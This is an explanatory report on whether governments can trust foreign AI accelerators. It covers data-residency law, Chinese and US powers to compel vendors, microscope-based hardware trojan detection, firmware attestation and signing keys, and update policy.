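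Saudi Arabia's privacy law, unlike Malaysia's, binds public bodies as well as companies. The government has also proposed a Global AI Hub Law, which would let foreigners keep data in the kingdom under their own countries' laws. The April 2025 draft has three kinds of hub, including private ones that only the guest country would operate, according to DGA Group's *Saudi Arabia introduces a draft Global AI Hub Law* (2025). The draft has not become law, according to CMS's undated guide, *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia*. If it passes, Saudi authorities could agree not to govern some of the data stored in the kingdom.

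### A login, a crash report, a model and an update

Suppose a private hospital in Malaysia, a ministry in Germany and an agency in Saudi Arabia each run foreign accelerators in their own data centres and keep all their data there. Each will probably face the following situations eventually.

If a cluster fails and an engineer employed by the vendor logs in from abroad to repair it, the files stay on their disks and the login breaks no storage rule. But European regulators treat remote access from outside the EU, including for technical support, as a transfer if the engineer can see personal data, so the German ministry would need a legal basis and safeguards. In May 2025 the Irish regulator fined TikTok €530 million, mostly because staff in China could remotely access European users' data without adequate guarantees. TikTok said it would appeal. The Saudi law covers disclosure to a party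 outside the kingdom as well as transfer, so it should apply to the login too. The Malaysian Act covers transfers of data to a place outside Malaysia but doesn't define a transfer, so the hospital's position is less certain. Malaysia's cloud policy is clearer that people should access critical data in a sovereign cloud only from within the country.

The next fault produces a crash report, and the operator sends it to the vendor for diagnosis. If the report contains fragments of a patient's record, personal data has left the country, and all three laws apply to the export. An operator can break the law without realising it if it has never looked inside the report or if its software sends reports automatically. Privacy law protects only information about people, so if the fragments come from a budget plan or a model's weights, the operator has to rely on secrecy law or its contract with the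 vendor.

Exporting a model is harder to classify. If the hospital trains a model on its patients' records, keeps every record at home and sends the weights to a partner abroad, whether personal data has left the country depends on what someone can extract from the model. In 2021 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered hundreds of passages of training text from the language model GPT-2, including names and contact details. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, concluded in 2024 that regulators must decide case by case whether a model is anonymous, based on how likely anyone is to extract personal data from it. Hamburg's regulator had argued earlier that year that language models don't store personal data. On the Board's view, a residency rule for personal data covers only some exported models. It would not cover a model that reveals nothing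 about any patient, even if that model contained most of what made the records commercially valuable.

Suppose the operator cuts every outside connection, and the vendor sends signed updates on a disk. No data leaves and nobody outside can log in, so the data centre complies fully with rules on storage, processing and transfer. A malicious update could still do harm. Data protection law requires the operator to take reasonable security measures, which might include testing an update before installing it. But the operator usually can't read the code, and the law doesn't cover the vendor, because the vendor never handles the data. Of the rules described here, only the EU's proposed Level IV would directly address the vendor's control, by excluding the vendor.

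Data-residency rules therefore work best on the crash report, where information visibly leaves the country. They also work on the login if the law counts remote viewing as a transfer. Their effect on the model is unpredictable, and they barely apply to the update.

### What Beijing can order

Customers of Chinese vendors worry most about China's National Intelligence Law of 2017. Article 7 requires organisations and citizens to support and assist national intelligence work in accordance with the law, and to keep secret what they learn about it. Article 14 lets intelligence agencies request that help, and Article 10 lets them work abroad as well as at home. Anyone who obstructs them risks up to 15 days' detention, or prosecution in serious cases. Article 27 lets people complain about abuses, but the law doesn't provide for a court hearing before a company has to comply.

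Huawei bases its reply on a 2018 opinion from the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun, which it submitted to the US telecoms regulator. Zhong Lun argued that Chinese law doesn't authorise the government to make equipment manufacturers install backdoors, and that the intelligence law doesn't cover Huawei's foreign subsidiaries. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, said in 2019 that the company would refuse any such request. The Swedish law firm Mannheimer Swartling read the intelligence law more broadly that year, as potentially covering Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. Donald Clarke, an American specialist in Chinese law, objected that the wording matters little because a Chinese company has no independent court in which to resist the state.

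Clarke's objection seems the more important one for a buyer. Article 7 is vague, and on its own it is weak evidence that anyone has ordered or will order a backdoor. But a legal opinion that such an order would be unlawful does little to reassure a buyer if the vendor can't enforce the opinion. The argument over foreign subsidiaries also matters less for accelerators than it might seem, because even if a Malaysian subsidiary installs the machines, the parent company in China controls the firmware, and nobody disputes that Chinese law applies to the parent.

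China's rules on reporting vulnerabilities are much more specific but receive less attention. Since September 2021, makers of network hardware and software in China have had to report vulnerabilities in their products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning about them. The rules also forbid passing unpublished vulnerabilities to foreign organisations other than the product's maker. In 2023, Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso traced routes by which these reports can reach the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency. If the rules apply to an Ascend product, its maker would have to tell the Chinese government about a serious flaw while customers abroad were still waiting for a fix. The state could then use that flaw to gain access without a backdoor or any help from the maker beyond the required report.

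The EU's proposed Level I appears to respond to rules of this kind, but as Devine describes it, the condition applies to the cloud provider. A European provider running Ascend chips might meet it, even though the company that knows most about flaws in those chips has to report them to Beijing. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act also requires early reports to public authorities within 24 hours, but only about vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting, which are far fewer than all the flaws a manufacturer discovers.

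### What Washington can order

The American CLOUD Act of 2018 requires providers of communication and computing services to produce data in their "possession, custody, or control", whether it is inside or outside the United States. A provider under American jurisdiction therefore cannot withhold data on the grounds that it is stored in Malaysia. Congress passed the law after Microsoft refused to comply with a 2013 US warrant for a customer's emails stored in Ireland and won in an appeals court.

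Under the Act, investigators still need a warrant or other legal process, and the US Justice Department says the Act creates no new power to make companies decrypt data. A provider can ask a court to cancel or narrow an order that conflicts with foreign law, but the Act's procedure for this applies only to countries that have signed an agreement with the United States under the Act, such as Britain and Australia. A provider facing conflicting American and Malaysian laws would have to rely on judges' general discretion to respect foreign law. Intelligence agencies have other powers, chiefly under section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets them require American service providers to help collect the communications of foreigners abroad. Congress has to renew section 702 periodically.

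American companies dispute how much this matters in practice. Amazon's cloud division said in 2025 that it had not disclosed any business or government customer's content stored outside the United States to the US government since it began reporting such figures in 2020. In June 2025, Microsoft's legal director in France told French senators under oath that the company could not guarantee that French data would never go to American authorities without France's consent, but added that this had never happened. Despite this record, the European Commission worries about what the law allows, and also about American sanctions cutting off services, according to Lawfare.

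Nvidia's position is different, because selling a chip doesn't make it a provider of computing services. If Telekom Malaysia runs Nvidia hardware itself, Nvidia has no files to hand over, though an ordinary American subpoena or warrant could reach a crash report stored on Nvidia's own servers. The CLOUD Act would fully apply to a cloud that an American company operates in Malaysia. For American hardware, legal exposure therefore depends more on who operates it than on which chip is used.

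Courts have not settled whether the US government can force a vendor to sign a harmful update. In 2016 the FBI obtained an order requiring Apple to write and sign software to help unlock a dead gunman's iPhone. Apple fought the order in public, and the government withdrew after getting into the phone another way, so no higher court ruled. The case shows that an American company can resist openly, which is a real difference from China. But this protects another country's ministry less than it protected Apple's American customers, because a secret intelligence order might never reach an open court and the ministry would have no vote in the United States.

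### What residency does achieve

Residency gives the host country authority over the operator. A Malaysian court can order a company in Kuala Lumpur to preserve files, remove a machine or explain an unexpected connection. If the same cluster were in Singapore, Malaysia would need the Singaporean government's help. The host country also keeps its data if a vendor withdraws or a foreign government orders a cut-off, although it may need other hardware to use the data.

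Inspectors can also visit a data centre in their own country. They can trace cables, copy logs and check who has logged in, and the operator can monitor what leaves the building. Without physical access, a government has to accept whatever the operator reports. A data embassy would weaken this advantage, because the host country's officials may be barred from entering. Luxembourg's officials, for example, can't enter Estonia's data embassy there without permission.

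Finally, the host can punish a breach, though penalties vary widely. The EU can fine a company up to 4% of its worldwide turnover for an unlawful transfer, and Saudi Arabia can impose fines of up to 5 million riyals (about $1.3 million). Malaysia's maximum fine is 1 million ringgit, or 0.05% of the budget for its national AI system, and it would not apply to the government's own handling of citizens' files. Germany also exempts its public authorities from data protection fines. Penalties usually fall on the operator, which can recover the money from a vendor at fault only if their contract allows it.

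## Can a buyer verify the chip?

A host country can remove an accelerator from a server on its own territory and send it to a laboratory. To rule out a hardware trojan, the laboratory would have to establish both that the chip matches its design and that the design itself contains no trojan. Most published research is about the first task and assumes that the designer is trustworthy but the factory may not be. A government that distrusts Huawei or Nvidia can't make that assumption, because those companies design the chips.

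### From a design to a piece of silicon

Engineers describe what a chip should do in a hardware description language, which looks much like program code. Software turns the description into a netlist, a list of logic gates and the connections between them. It then turns the netlist into a layout, a drawing of the shapes the factory will print on the silicon. Most of the logic in a layout consists of standard cells, ready-made blocks that each do one simple thing, such as inverting a signal.

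If somebody at the factory alters the layout before printing, a laboratory can look for the change by comparing the chip with a trusted reference, either the original layout file or a chip that it knows to be clean. If the vendor's own engineers put the trojan in the design, the chip will match the layout. The laboratory then has to work out what every part of the design is for, using either the vendor's full design files or a design reconstructed from pictures of the chip (reverse engineering).

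Design files from a distrusted vendor are still useful. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, describes three checks. Inspectors check that the chip has the layout the vendor disclosed, that this layout contains the disclosed circuit and nothing else, and that the circuit has no backdoor. A vendor that handed over a clean design but built a different one would fail one of the first two checks.

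### Testing a chip without destroying it

The cheapest method is electrical testing, in which a machine feeds signals into the chip and checks the output. Factories already do this to find manufacturing faults. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026) recommends it as a routine step but warns that a trojan with a rare enough trigger will pass. If the trigger were one particular 64-bit number, a machine testing a billion numbers a second would need about 585 years to try them all.

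Side-channel measurement compares a running chip's power use or electromagnetic emissions with those of a clean chip. It is also fairly cheap and does no damage. But a dormant circuit uses very little power, and no two clean chips behave identically, so a trojan as small as the one Warnecke and colleagues built could be lost among the ordinary differences.

X-rays can produce a three-dimensional picture of a chip and leave it working, so in theory a buyer could check every chip in an order. But the sharpest X-ray images have needed a synchrotron, a building-sized research machine that very few countries own. Infrared light also passes through silicon, but it produces less sharp images.

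That leaves the scanning electron microscope, which can show individual cells. Technicians first have to grind or etch away the material covering the cells, which destroys the chip. The equipment is expensive, and each chip takes many hours of skilled work.

### The Bochum experiment

The most useful public test of this method is *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (Puschner, Moos and colleagues, 2023), by researchers in Bochum, Germany, and their partners. It compared four real chips with their design files. The chips came from four manufacturing generations, labelled 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometres, with smaller numbers for newer and denser chips.

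Moos had designed the chips during doctoral research and had both the design files and the finished chips. Nobody could add a trojan to a finished chip, so a "red team" altered the files instead, according to *Detecting Manipulations in Microchips*, an account from HGI, the university's IT security institute. The team made ten changes at random positions in each file. Four made it look as if an attacker had replaced filler with a working cell, and six as if an attacker had swapped one cell for another.

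A "blue team" then looked for the changes without knowing where they were. It removed the silicon from the back of each chip until the cells were visible, took thousands of microscope images, stitched them together and lined them up with the design file. Software compared each cell with a reference image of the same cell type.

| Generation | Cells searched | Area | Alterations found | False alarms | Imaging time |
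|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 2.09 mm² | 10 of 10 | 136 | 34 hours |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 1.85 mm² | 10 of 10 | 6 | 23 hours |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 1.05 mm² | 10 of 10 | 15 | 53 hours |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 0.96 mm² | 7 of 10 | 360 | 36 hours |

The blue team found 37 of the 40 alterations. All three misses were swapped cells on the 28-nanometre chip. The team also raised 517 false alarms among 3.4 million cells, and dust or debris caused 161 of them. According to HGI, one speck of dust or a hair could hide a whole row of cells on the newest chip. An analyst could check 517 suspicious cells by hand, so the result is encouraging for small chips from a distrusted factory.

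Accelerators are far larger. The die of Nvidia's H100 has 80 billion transistors and measures 814 square millimetres, about 850 times the area that the team searched on its 28-nanometre chip. At the same imaging speed, one microscope would need about three and a half years to cover it. The H100's "4-nanometre" process also places neighbouring transistors less than half as far apart as a 28-nanometre process does, although such labels no longer measure any actual part of a chip. Pixels half as wide would quadruple the time to about 14 years. Nvidia's newer B300 has two dies of roughly the same size as the H100's. Huawei's 910C uses an older, 7-nanometre process, but its dies also measure hundreds of square millimetres.

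False alarms would also increase, to about 245,000 for a chip with a billion cells at the 28-nanometre rate. The Bochum team photographed only the bottom layer, where the cells are, so it would have missed a change confined to the wiring above. Baker and colleagues cite a figure of up to 100 layers for modern chips.

They suggest that a laboratory could strip many copies of the chip, each down to a different layer, and scan them all at once with several electron beams per microscope. That would save years, but it would take more equipment and destroy more chips. The laboratory could also scan only the part of the chip that handles security, but it would miss a trojan anywhere else.

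### Cells that look the same

Dorschel and colleagues reanalysed the Bochum images with software that compares the positions of vias rather than whole pictures. Vias are tiny vertical connectors that appear as bright dots. The software found all 24 swapped cells, including the three that the original team had missed, and cut false alarms about swaps on the 28-nanometre chip from 343 to 91. On the 65-nanometre chip, however, false alarms rose from six to more than 5,000 because the software mistook bright blemishes in the images for vias.

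The researchers also found that some cells that do different things look the same from behind, which makes inspection harder. To separate this problem from poor photography, they averaged up to 50 images of each type of cell, then scored pairs of the resulting patterns from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical). Five pairs scored 1 at 28 nanometres, as did one pair at 40 and one at 90. Most of the closest pairs were opposites, such as a cell that passes a signal on unchanged and one that inverts it. In a simulated processor, swapping two or three such cells was enough to disable a security check.

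The Bochum red team placed its changes at random, whereas a skilled attacker would choose swaps that are hard to see, so the 37 out of 40 probably overstates how well the method works. A sharper image of the same layer wouldn't distinguish two cells whose vias are in identical places. More specialised microscopy, which shows how the factory has chemically treated the silicon, could distinguish some of them, but would be expensive to use across a whole die. The researchers expect the problem to get worse in newer generations, although they examined only one 28-nanometre chip.

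Leaving nine types of cell out of the 28-nanometre design removed the indistinguishable pairs and made the chip just 0.013% larger. Only the designer can make this change, but a buyer could ask for it in a contract, and it would help against a dishonest factory. Other ways of hardening a layout are less reliable. In *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs*, 23 chip designers in four teams tried to protect 7-nanometre layouts against three expert attackers, and even the best layouts kept some exploitable weaknesses.

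### How many chips would the laboratory need?

Suppose a ministry orders 2,008 accelerators, enough for 251 servers with eight each, and suspects that somebody has altered about 20 of them. If it picks *n* chips at random, the chance that the sample includes at least one altered chip is

1 − C(1988, *n*) / C(2008, *n*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. The chance reaches 95% when *n* is roughly 280. If somebody has altered only one chip, the chance is simply *n*/2008, and the ministry has to test about 1,908.

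Microscope inspection destroys the chips it tests. At the prices Epoch AI uses, 280 chips would cost about $5.6 million for Huawei's Ascend 950DT and $11.2 million for Nvidia's B300, before laboratory fees. Testing 1,908 chips would leave the ministry with 100 accelerators. These sample sizes are large enough only if the laboratory recognises every altered chip it inspects. If it recognised only half, the ministry would have to test about 560 chips instead of 280.

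An attacker may need fewer altered chips than the twenty assumed. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, point out that copying a powerful model may require compromising only one device. They propose assigning chips to customers at random, so that nobody can steer a bad batch towards a chosen victim. A ministry that orders directly from the vendor gives up that protection. However, it could buy some of its chips through an ordinary dealer and compare them with the rest, which might expose tampering aimed at the ministry.

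Comparing chips wouldn't expose a trojan in the design, because all 2,008 chips and those from the dealer would carry it. Testing more of them doesn't help without a clean reference, but a single chip would be enough if the laboratory could fully understand it.

### What reviewers could do with the design files

*AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification* (Hasan, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) illustrates what such a review involves. The researchers used AI agents to examine part of the NVIDIA Deep Learning Accelerator, a small design whose source code Nvidia has published. The agents listed what needed protecting, worked out how someone might attack it, and wrote tests to run on a simulation of the circuit.

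The part they chose receives configuration commands and passes them to the rest of the accelerator. The agents sent it 31 commands, and it accepted every one without checking who had sent it. The researchers saw 30 of them reach other parts of the design, while the last went to an unused address. The missing check could let an intruder redirect data, but the researchers don't call it a vulnerability in the whole chip, because whoever builds the design into a larger chip may check the sender before a command reaches this part.

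Source code was useful here because it let the agents trace the missing check to a single line. To judge how dangerous the flaw is, reviewers also need the design of everything around the affected part. As with the FPGA backdoor, even that may not show whether anybody meant harm.

To verify a full-sized accelerator, a buyer would also have to confirm that the source code produced the chip. One way is to rerun the design software and compare the layouts, though the software may not produce the same layout twice. Baker and colleagues cite a figure of 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores working in parallel on one modern design. They list matching a scanned chip to its source code as an open research problem. Mathematical proofs can establish that a small, well-defined circuit meets its specification. In 2025 such proofs took a lot of labour and were hard to apply to complex chips, though the RAND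 team expected AI to reduce the labour.

The vendor would have to agree to all this, and neither Nvidia nor Huawei publishes the designs of its data-centre accelerators. Epoch AI's estimates imply that an order of 2,008 chips is about 0.03% of Nvidia's output for 2026 and 0.13% of Huawei's, so one ministry is unlikely to obtain either company's most valuable secrets. A group of countries buying together might have more success, especially if their reviewers worked on the vendor's premises and took no files away.

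### A guard beside the chip

If buyers can't verify an accelerator, they might install a separate device alongside it that they can verify. This idea comes from research on how rival states could check each other's compliance with an AI agreement. Baker and colleagues doubt that the security features inside current accelerators could support such checks. They call the features' record mixed at best and note that nobody can repair a flaw in the silicon after manufacture. Separate devices can be simpler, and each side can inspect them before installation.

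Aarne and Petrie develop one version, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee. A small security processor sits beside the accelerator in a sealed enclosure and can report on or restrict what the accelerator does. Opening the enclosure disables the device. Everyone has to trust the security processor, and Aarne and Petrie consider three ways to achieve that. States could review an existing design together, or create a new one jointly and make each other justify every choice. If neither worked, two rival blocs could each supply a processor built to the same specification. All traffic would pass through both processors, and the device would lock if their outputs differed.

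Aarne and Petrie argue that a country outside both blocs could trust the paired version as long as it believed the blocs wouldn't collude. Their example of a bearable expense is doubling the security cost from 5% to 10% of the hardware's price. Pairing would better protect the host country against leaks but expose it more to a shutdown, because a device that locks whenever its two processors disagree lets either bloc lock it by making its own processor disagree.

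A ministry running its own machines has an easier problem than the one these researchers address. In their scenario, the chip's owner may be cheating, so the guard has to withstand attacks by the people who control the building. The ministry distrusts only the supplier, so it could use a simpler guard without a self-destructing enclosure, buy it from a company it trusts, and place it where traffic leaves the server.

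Such a guard could block a leak, but it couldn't detect wrong answers from the accelerator. Baker and colleagues mention checking answers by running the same computation on devices from different suppliers, since two vendors who aren't cooperating are unlikely to have planted the same error. Malaysia's plan for separate Chinese and American systems would make this possible, at least for data allowed on both. Operators would have to tolerate small rounding differences between the chips, and they would catch a planted error only if they happened to repeat a request that triggered it.

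None of this can yet be bought as a product proven for the purpose. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) estimated that the full security module would take two to five years to develop and introduce. They thought one version could be designed and tested in under two years and then fitted to existing chips. They estimated that a data centre that rival states could both trust would take one to six years. They had little confidence in these figures, which assume a political effort like the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001.

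Spending has been far below that level. Baker and colleagues count $4.1 million in grants for the module in 2024, with $2 million to $10 million expected afterwards for a wider group of hardware mechanisms. Researchers still have to work out how to make the enclosure withstand attacks by a state's laboratories, according to O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*. A ministry with its own guarded building could do without an enclosure that strong.

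If the modules do arrive, they may not come on the host country's terms. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a scenario in which they become common in "tier 2" countries, the middle group in an export scheme the United States has since dropped, before states adopt them more widely. A third country's first security module might then be one that the United States had required so that it could check what the country was doing with its chips.

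## Can a buyer verify the firmware and software?

Every update can change the code that runs on an accelerator, even though its circuits stay the same after delivery. Code is in some ways easier to inspect than silicon, because an inspector can copy it without destroying anything and one copy represents every machine that runs it. But the vendor has to supply code that people can read, and the inspector has to confirm that the machines run it.

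### From power-on to the first answer

An accelerator starts in stages, and at most stages the code already running checks the next piece of code before starting it. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) is a detailed outside account of how this works on Nvidia's H100. Nvidia leaves much of the process undocumented, so the researchers pieced it together from patents, published code and the messages between the driver and the chip.

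The chip first runs boot code stored in its read-only memory, which nobody can change after manufacture, not even the vendor. The boot code loads the next program and checks its digital signature. The vendor signs programs with a private key that it keeps secret. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the vendor signed a program and that nobody has altered it since.

The chip also needs a way to tell which public key to trust. *Secure Boot* explains how this works on Huawei's Kunpeng server processors. One-time fuses in the processor hold a hash of Huawei's root public key. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from every bit of a file. At start-up, the boot code hashes the public key that came with the next program and compares the result with the hash in the fuses. If they match, it then checks a second-level certificate, and the program can run. Nobody can reset the fuses,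 so Huawei's key controls these early stages for the life of the processor.

On the H100, a small security processor checks Nvidia's signature on the firmware for another processor, which then sets up the GPU and manages its resources. Ascend firmware includes the chip's own operating system and power management, according to Huawei's *Software Package Preparation*. *Ascend-CC* (2024), a research design for protecting data on Huawei's chips, describes a similar signature check that uses a key the vendor fuses into the chip.

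The driver runs on the host, so the operator can control it by setting Linux to load only drivers the operator has signed. But this protects little if nothing has checked the operating system itself. Kunpeng servers can check the program that loads the operating system, but this check is off by default for compatibility, so the buyer has to turn it on. The buyer can also import its own certificates for the check.

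The programming library (CUDA or CANN) runs above the driver, as does the application, such as the program that passes the clerk's request to the language model. The operator chooses which copies of both to install.

| Stage | Who decides what may run | What an inspector can read: Nvidia | What an inspector can read: Ascend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boot code | Vendor, at manufacture | Nothing without the vendor's help | Nothing without the vendor's help |
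| Firmware | Vendor, with its signing key | Machine code | Machine code |
| Driver, core part | Operator, with its own key if it sets up the check | Source code | Source code, plus some ready-made libraries |
| Programming library | Operator | Mostly machine code | Mostly source code |
| Application | Operator | Often source code | Often source code |

### What Nvidia and Huawei publish

With every driver release, Nvidia publishes the source code of the part that runs inside the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Nvidia says Blackwell and later GPUs work only with this open version. The rest of the driver and the core of CUDA remain closed. The open part also leaves much of the work to the firmware. Gu and colleagues decoded 1,588 types of command on the channel between the two. Inspectors who read the driver can see which commands it sends, but not what the firmware does with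 them.

Huawei now publishes more of its programming library, CANN, than Nvidia does of its own. Huawei's *Ascend* (2025) promised to publish all of CANN's operators by the end of September 2025 and other core components in December. Operators are small programs that each do one calculation, such as multiplying two grids of numbers. By May 2026 the company had published more than 50 code repositories and 800 operators, according to Zhang's *鲲鹏昇腾开发者大会2026在京举办 共筑Agentic AI时代算力底座* (2026).

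CANN's compiler, which turns developers' code into instructions for the chip, was a partial exception. Huawei planned to open only the compiler's interfaces, The Digital Insider reported in *Huawei details open-source AI development roadmap at Huawei Connect 2025* (2025). It has since released the foundation layer of its BiSheng compiler, according to Open Source For You's *Huawei Open Sources AscendNPU IR And Triton-Ascend* (2026).

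Huawei first released source code for the Ascend driver in December 2025, according to CANN's *driver* page. CANN's *Quick Start* shows that this code is incomplete, because compiling it requires prebuilt binary libraries, which the build process downloads automatically. The firmware is a separate package, downloaded from Huawei's website.

Anyone may study, change and share Nvidia's open driver code, but Huawei's *CANN Open Software License Agreement Version 2.0* allows use of its code only to develop software for systems with Huawei's AI processors or software. Huawei can end the licence if a user breaks the terms or sues anyone for infringing intellectual property through the code, and the user must then delete the code. The licence doesn't list security review as a permitted purpose, so a government planning a review should get Huawei's written permission.

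### Matching source code to the machine

Reviewers who have the source code can look for accidental flaws, such as a missing password check, and for features that nobody can explain, such as a command that copies memory to an outside address. But the machine may not be running the code they read.

In 2024, Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found a backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression tool in many Linux systems. He had noticed that logins were taking about half a second too long. The script that activated the backdoor was in the packages prepared for release but not in the public code repository, so someone who read only the repository would have missed part of the attack.

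Binary equivalence is proof that the software on a device came from the source code that inspectors read. A compiler turns source code into a binary, the machine code that a device runs. Inspectors usually establish equivalence with a reproducible build, in which they and the vendor compile the same source with the same tools and settings. If the resulting files are identical to the last bit, the inspectors know that the vendor's file came from that source.

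Suppose inspectors compile a driver from the vendor's source code, and its hash doesn't match the hash of the vendor's compiled file. The mismatch shows that the files differ but not by how much, because changing even one bit produces a completely different hash. The inspectors then compare the files directly and find that 12 of 48 million bytes differ. The difference is harmless if those bytes only record the build time and part of a folder name on the vendor's computer. But if they contain an instruction to skip a password check, the inspectors may have found a backdoor, or the vendor may have sent them the source code for a different version.

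Vendors can prevent most harmless mismatches by using the same date, folder names, file order and compiler version for every build. If both sides do this, recompile and get matching hashes for the complete files, the inspectors know that everything in the vendor's binary came from the source code or the compiler. They still need to check that both are safe. Ken Thompson, a co-creator of Unix, explained in 1984 how a compiler could insert a backdoor that appears in no source code.

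The Ascend driver avoids part of this problem because it compiles with GCC, a free compiler that Huawei doesn't control. But both builds would include the ready-made libraries unread, so matching hashes wouldn't show what the libraries contain. Builds of old and complicated products can be much harder to match, as British inspectors found with Huawei's telecom equipment.

A buyer can compile the open parts of either company's driver and install its own build, so it doesn't need the comparison for those parts. It can't do this with firmware, because the device runs only firmware the vendor has signed. A reproducible build would still help, because the vendor's signature would also be valid for firmware the inspectors built themselves, if it matched the vendor's exactly. But they would need the firmware's source code, which neither Nvidia nor Huawei appears to publish for its data-centre accelerators.

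### What a signed report can prove

After inspectors approve a version, the operator needs to know that the machines are still running it. Remote attestation provides evidence of this in the form of a signed report from the device. On the H100 it works as follows:

1. During manufacture, Nvidia puts a unique secret key into each GPU and issues a certificate for it.
2. At start-up, the GPU hashes its firmware and combines the result with the secret key to create a second key. Different firmware therefore produces a different second key.
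3. A program called a verifier requests a report. The GPU lists 64 measurements, which are hashes of its firmware and settings, and signs the list with the second key.
4. The verifier follows a chain of five certificates up to Nvidia's root certificate and checks with an Nvidia service that none of them has lost its validity.
5. The verifier downloads the expected measurements from another Nvidia service and compares them with the report.

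If a GPU passes attestation, the verifier has good evidence that it is a real Nvidia GPU running firmware that Nvidia approved. But the GPU would also pass if Nvidia signed harmful firmware and published matching measurements, so attestation does not show that the vendor is honest. A dishonest vendor could also keep copies of the secret keys and use them to sign false reports.

Blackwell chips also depend on the manufacturer's keys, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026). So does the accelerator in *Confidential Machine Learning within Graphcore IPUs* (2022), even though its British maker, Graphcore, helped publish the start-up design. Intel (2026) offers a service that can check reports from Nvidia GPUs, but the manufacturer's keys still produce the signatures on those reports. Researchers have also broken some attestation systems,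 and the repairs often require new firmware.

Confidential computing systems protect customers' data from the data centre's operator, not from the chipmaker, so they can hinder a ministry that runs its own machines. Gu and colleagues tried to read all 4.2 million positions in the H100's main block of control registers, which hold the chip's settings and status. With Nvidia's confidential computing mode off, 7.94% of them returned a nonzero value. With it on, 0.02% did, and the researchers want Nvidia to explain what those 1,042 positions are for. *Ascend-CC* would similarly block debugging commands. Both designs would block the host country's inspectors as well as a dishonest operator.

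Attestation can also conflict with isolation. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence checks GPUs through the company's attestation service and sends monitoring data from the data centre to the cloud. A ministry that has isolated its data centre would have to allow that traffic or find a way to run the checks locally.

Attestation is still useful against people other than the vendor, because it could reveal that an intruder or someone along the delivery route had installed unapproved firmware. It becomes more useful if the ministry records the measurements of the version it inspected and rejects every other version, including later ones that the vendor has approved. The vendor then can't quietly give one ministry a special version, as long as the boot code measures the firmware correctly.

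### Giving the host country a key

A buyer would have more control if the chip also checked for the buyer's signature. In OpenTitan, an open design for a security chip, one stage of the start-up checks the next against a key that belongs to the chip's current owner, according to Open Se Cura. Huawei already offers something similar for one of its network cards, with instructions for how a customer can install its own root key to protect firmware it has signed. Neither Huawei nor Nvidia appears to offer this for accelerator firmware.

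Sharing control may be more realistic than replacing the vendor's key, since few ministries could write their own accelerator firmware. Caliptra is an open design for the part of a chip that checks and measures firmware. CHIPS Alliance, the industry group that publishes the specification, says it supports dual signatures, so that the manufacturer can vouch for the firmware and the owner can block updates it hasn't authorised. Microsoft says version 2.1 also allows ownership to change hands. That would help a ministry that bought chips through a dealer.

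If every update needed signatures from both the vendor and the ministry, the vendor's home state could still order a malicious update, but the update wouldn't run until the ministry signed it. The ministry would have time to inspect the update and could make sure that every machine received the same version, but it would gain very little if it signed everything it received. It also couldn't install its own repairs if the vendor stopped issuing updates, because those repairs would need the vendor's signature.

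Because Caliptra's design is public, outsiders can look for flaws in both its circuits and its firmware. Microsoft hired the security firm NCC Group (2023) to do so. However, according to CHIPS Alliance, the specification doesn't cover how a chipmaker builds Caliptra into its silicon. A buyer would still have to confirm that the finished chip contains the published design and that no other circuit bypasses it. Baker and colleagues say that well-tested open designs for secure start-up still need to be developed and adopted in leading AI chips. A buyer could ask for such a design in future chips, but nobody can add it to existing ones.

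### Freezing or updating

Once inspectors have approved the firmware, the ministry must decide whether to install each update. If it refuses one, it keeps the code it inspected but leaves known flaws unpatched, including any like the Nvidia driver flaw that let a program reach every GPU in a server. Installing the update may mean running code that nobody outside the vendor has read. Inspecting every version first may not be practical. If an inspection takes six months and the vendor releases an update every three months, two newer versions will be out by the time the inspectors finish.

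Gu and colleagues found that the H100's main firmware usually comes with the driver. Nvidia also requires the open driver code and the rest of the driver package to be the same version. To fix a flaw in the open code, a ministry will therefore normally have to accept new firmware whose source code it can't read.

The decision may also be hard to reverse. Some devices block a return to older firmware after an update, to stop attackers from reinstalling a version with known flaws. A ministry should find out whether its accelerators do this before it installs any update.

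How long an update can wait depends on who can reach the machines. The operator of an isolated system with one trusted group of users can usually wait for an inspection, because an outside attacker has no easy way in. A cloud provider that rents GPUs to strangers may have to patch within days. It could first install the update on a few test machines and watch for unexpected connections, but a well-hidden function might go undetected in those few days.

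Inspectors can save time by examining only what has changed. If they have the source code, they may need to read only a few dozen new lines to check a small fix. This is harder if they have only the binary, because the same fix can move thousands of instructions to new positions, and inspectors have to separate those harmless shifts from real changes. A vendor could make this easier by issuing security fixes separately from new features.

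### Whether AI makes inspection cheaper

AI models can now read large amounts of code and find flaws that human reviewers missed, which makes a first review cheaper and repeated reviews much more practical. Repairs haven't kept up. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws found by its AI models. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026), the security firm VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in the ledger and another 4,866 reported to the software's maintainers. Only about 4% were marked as fixed.

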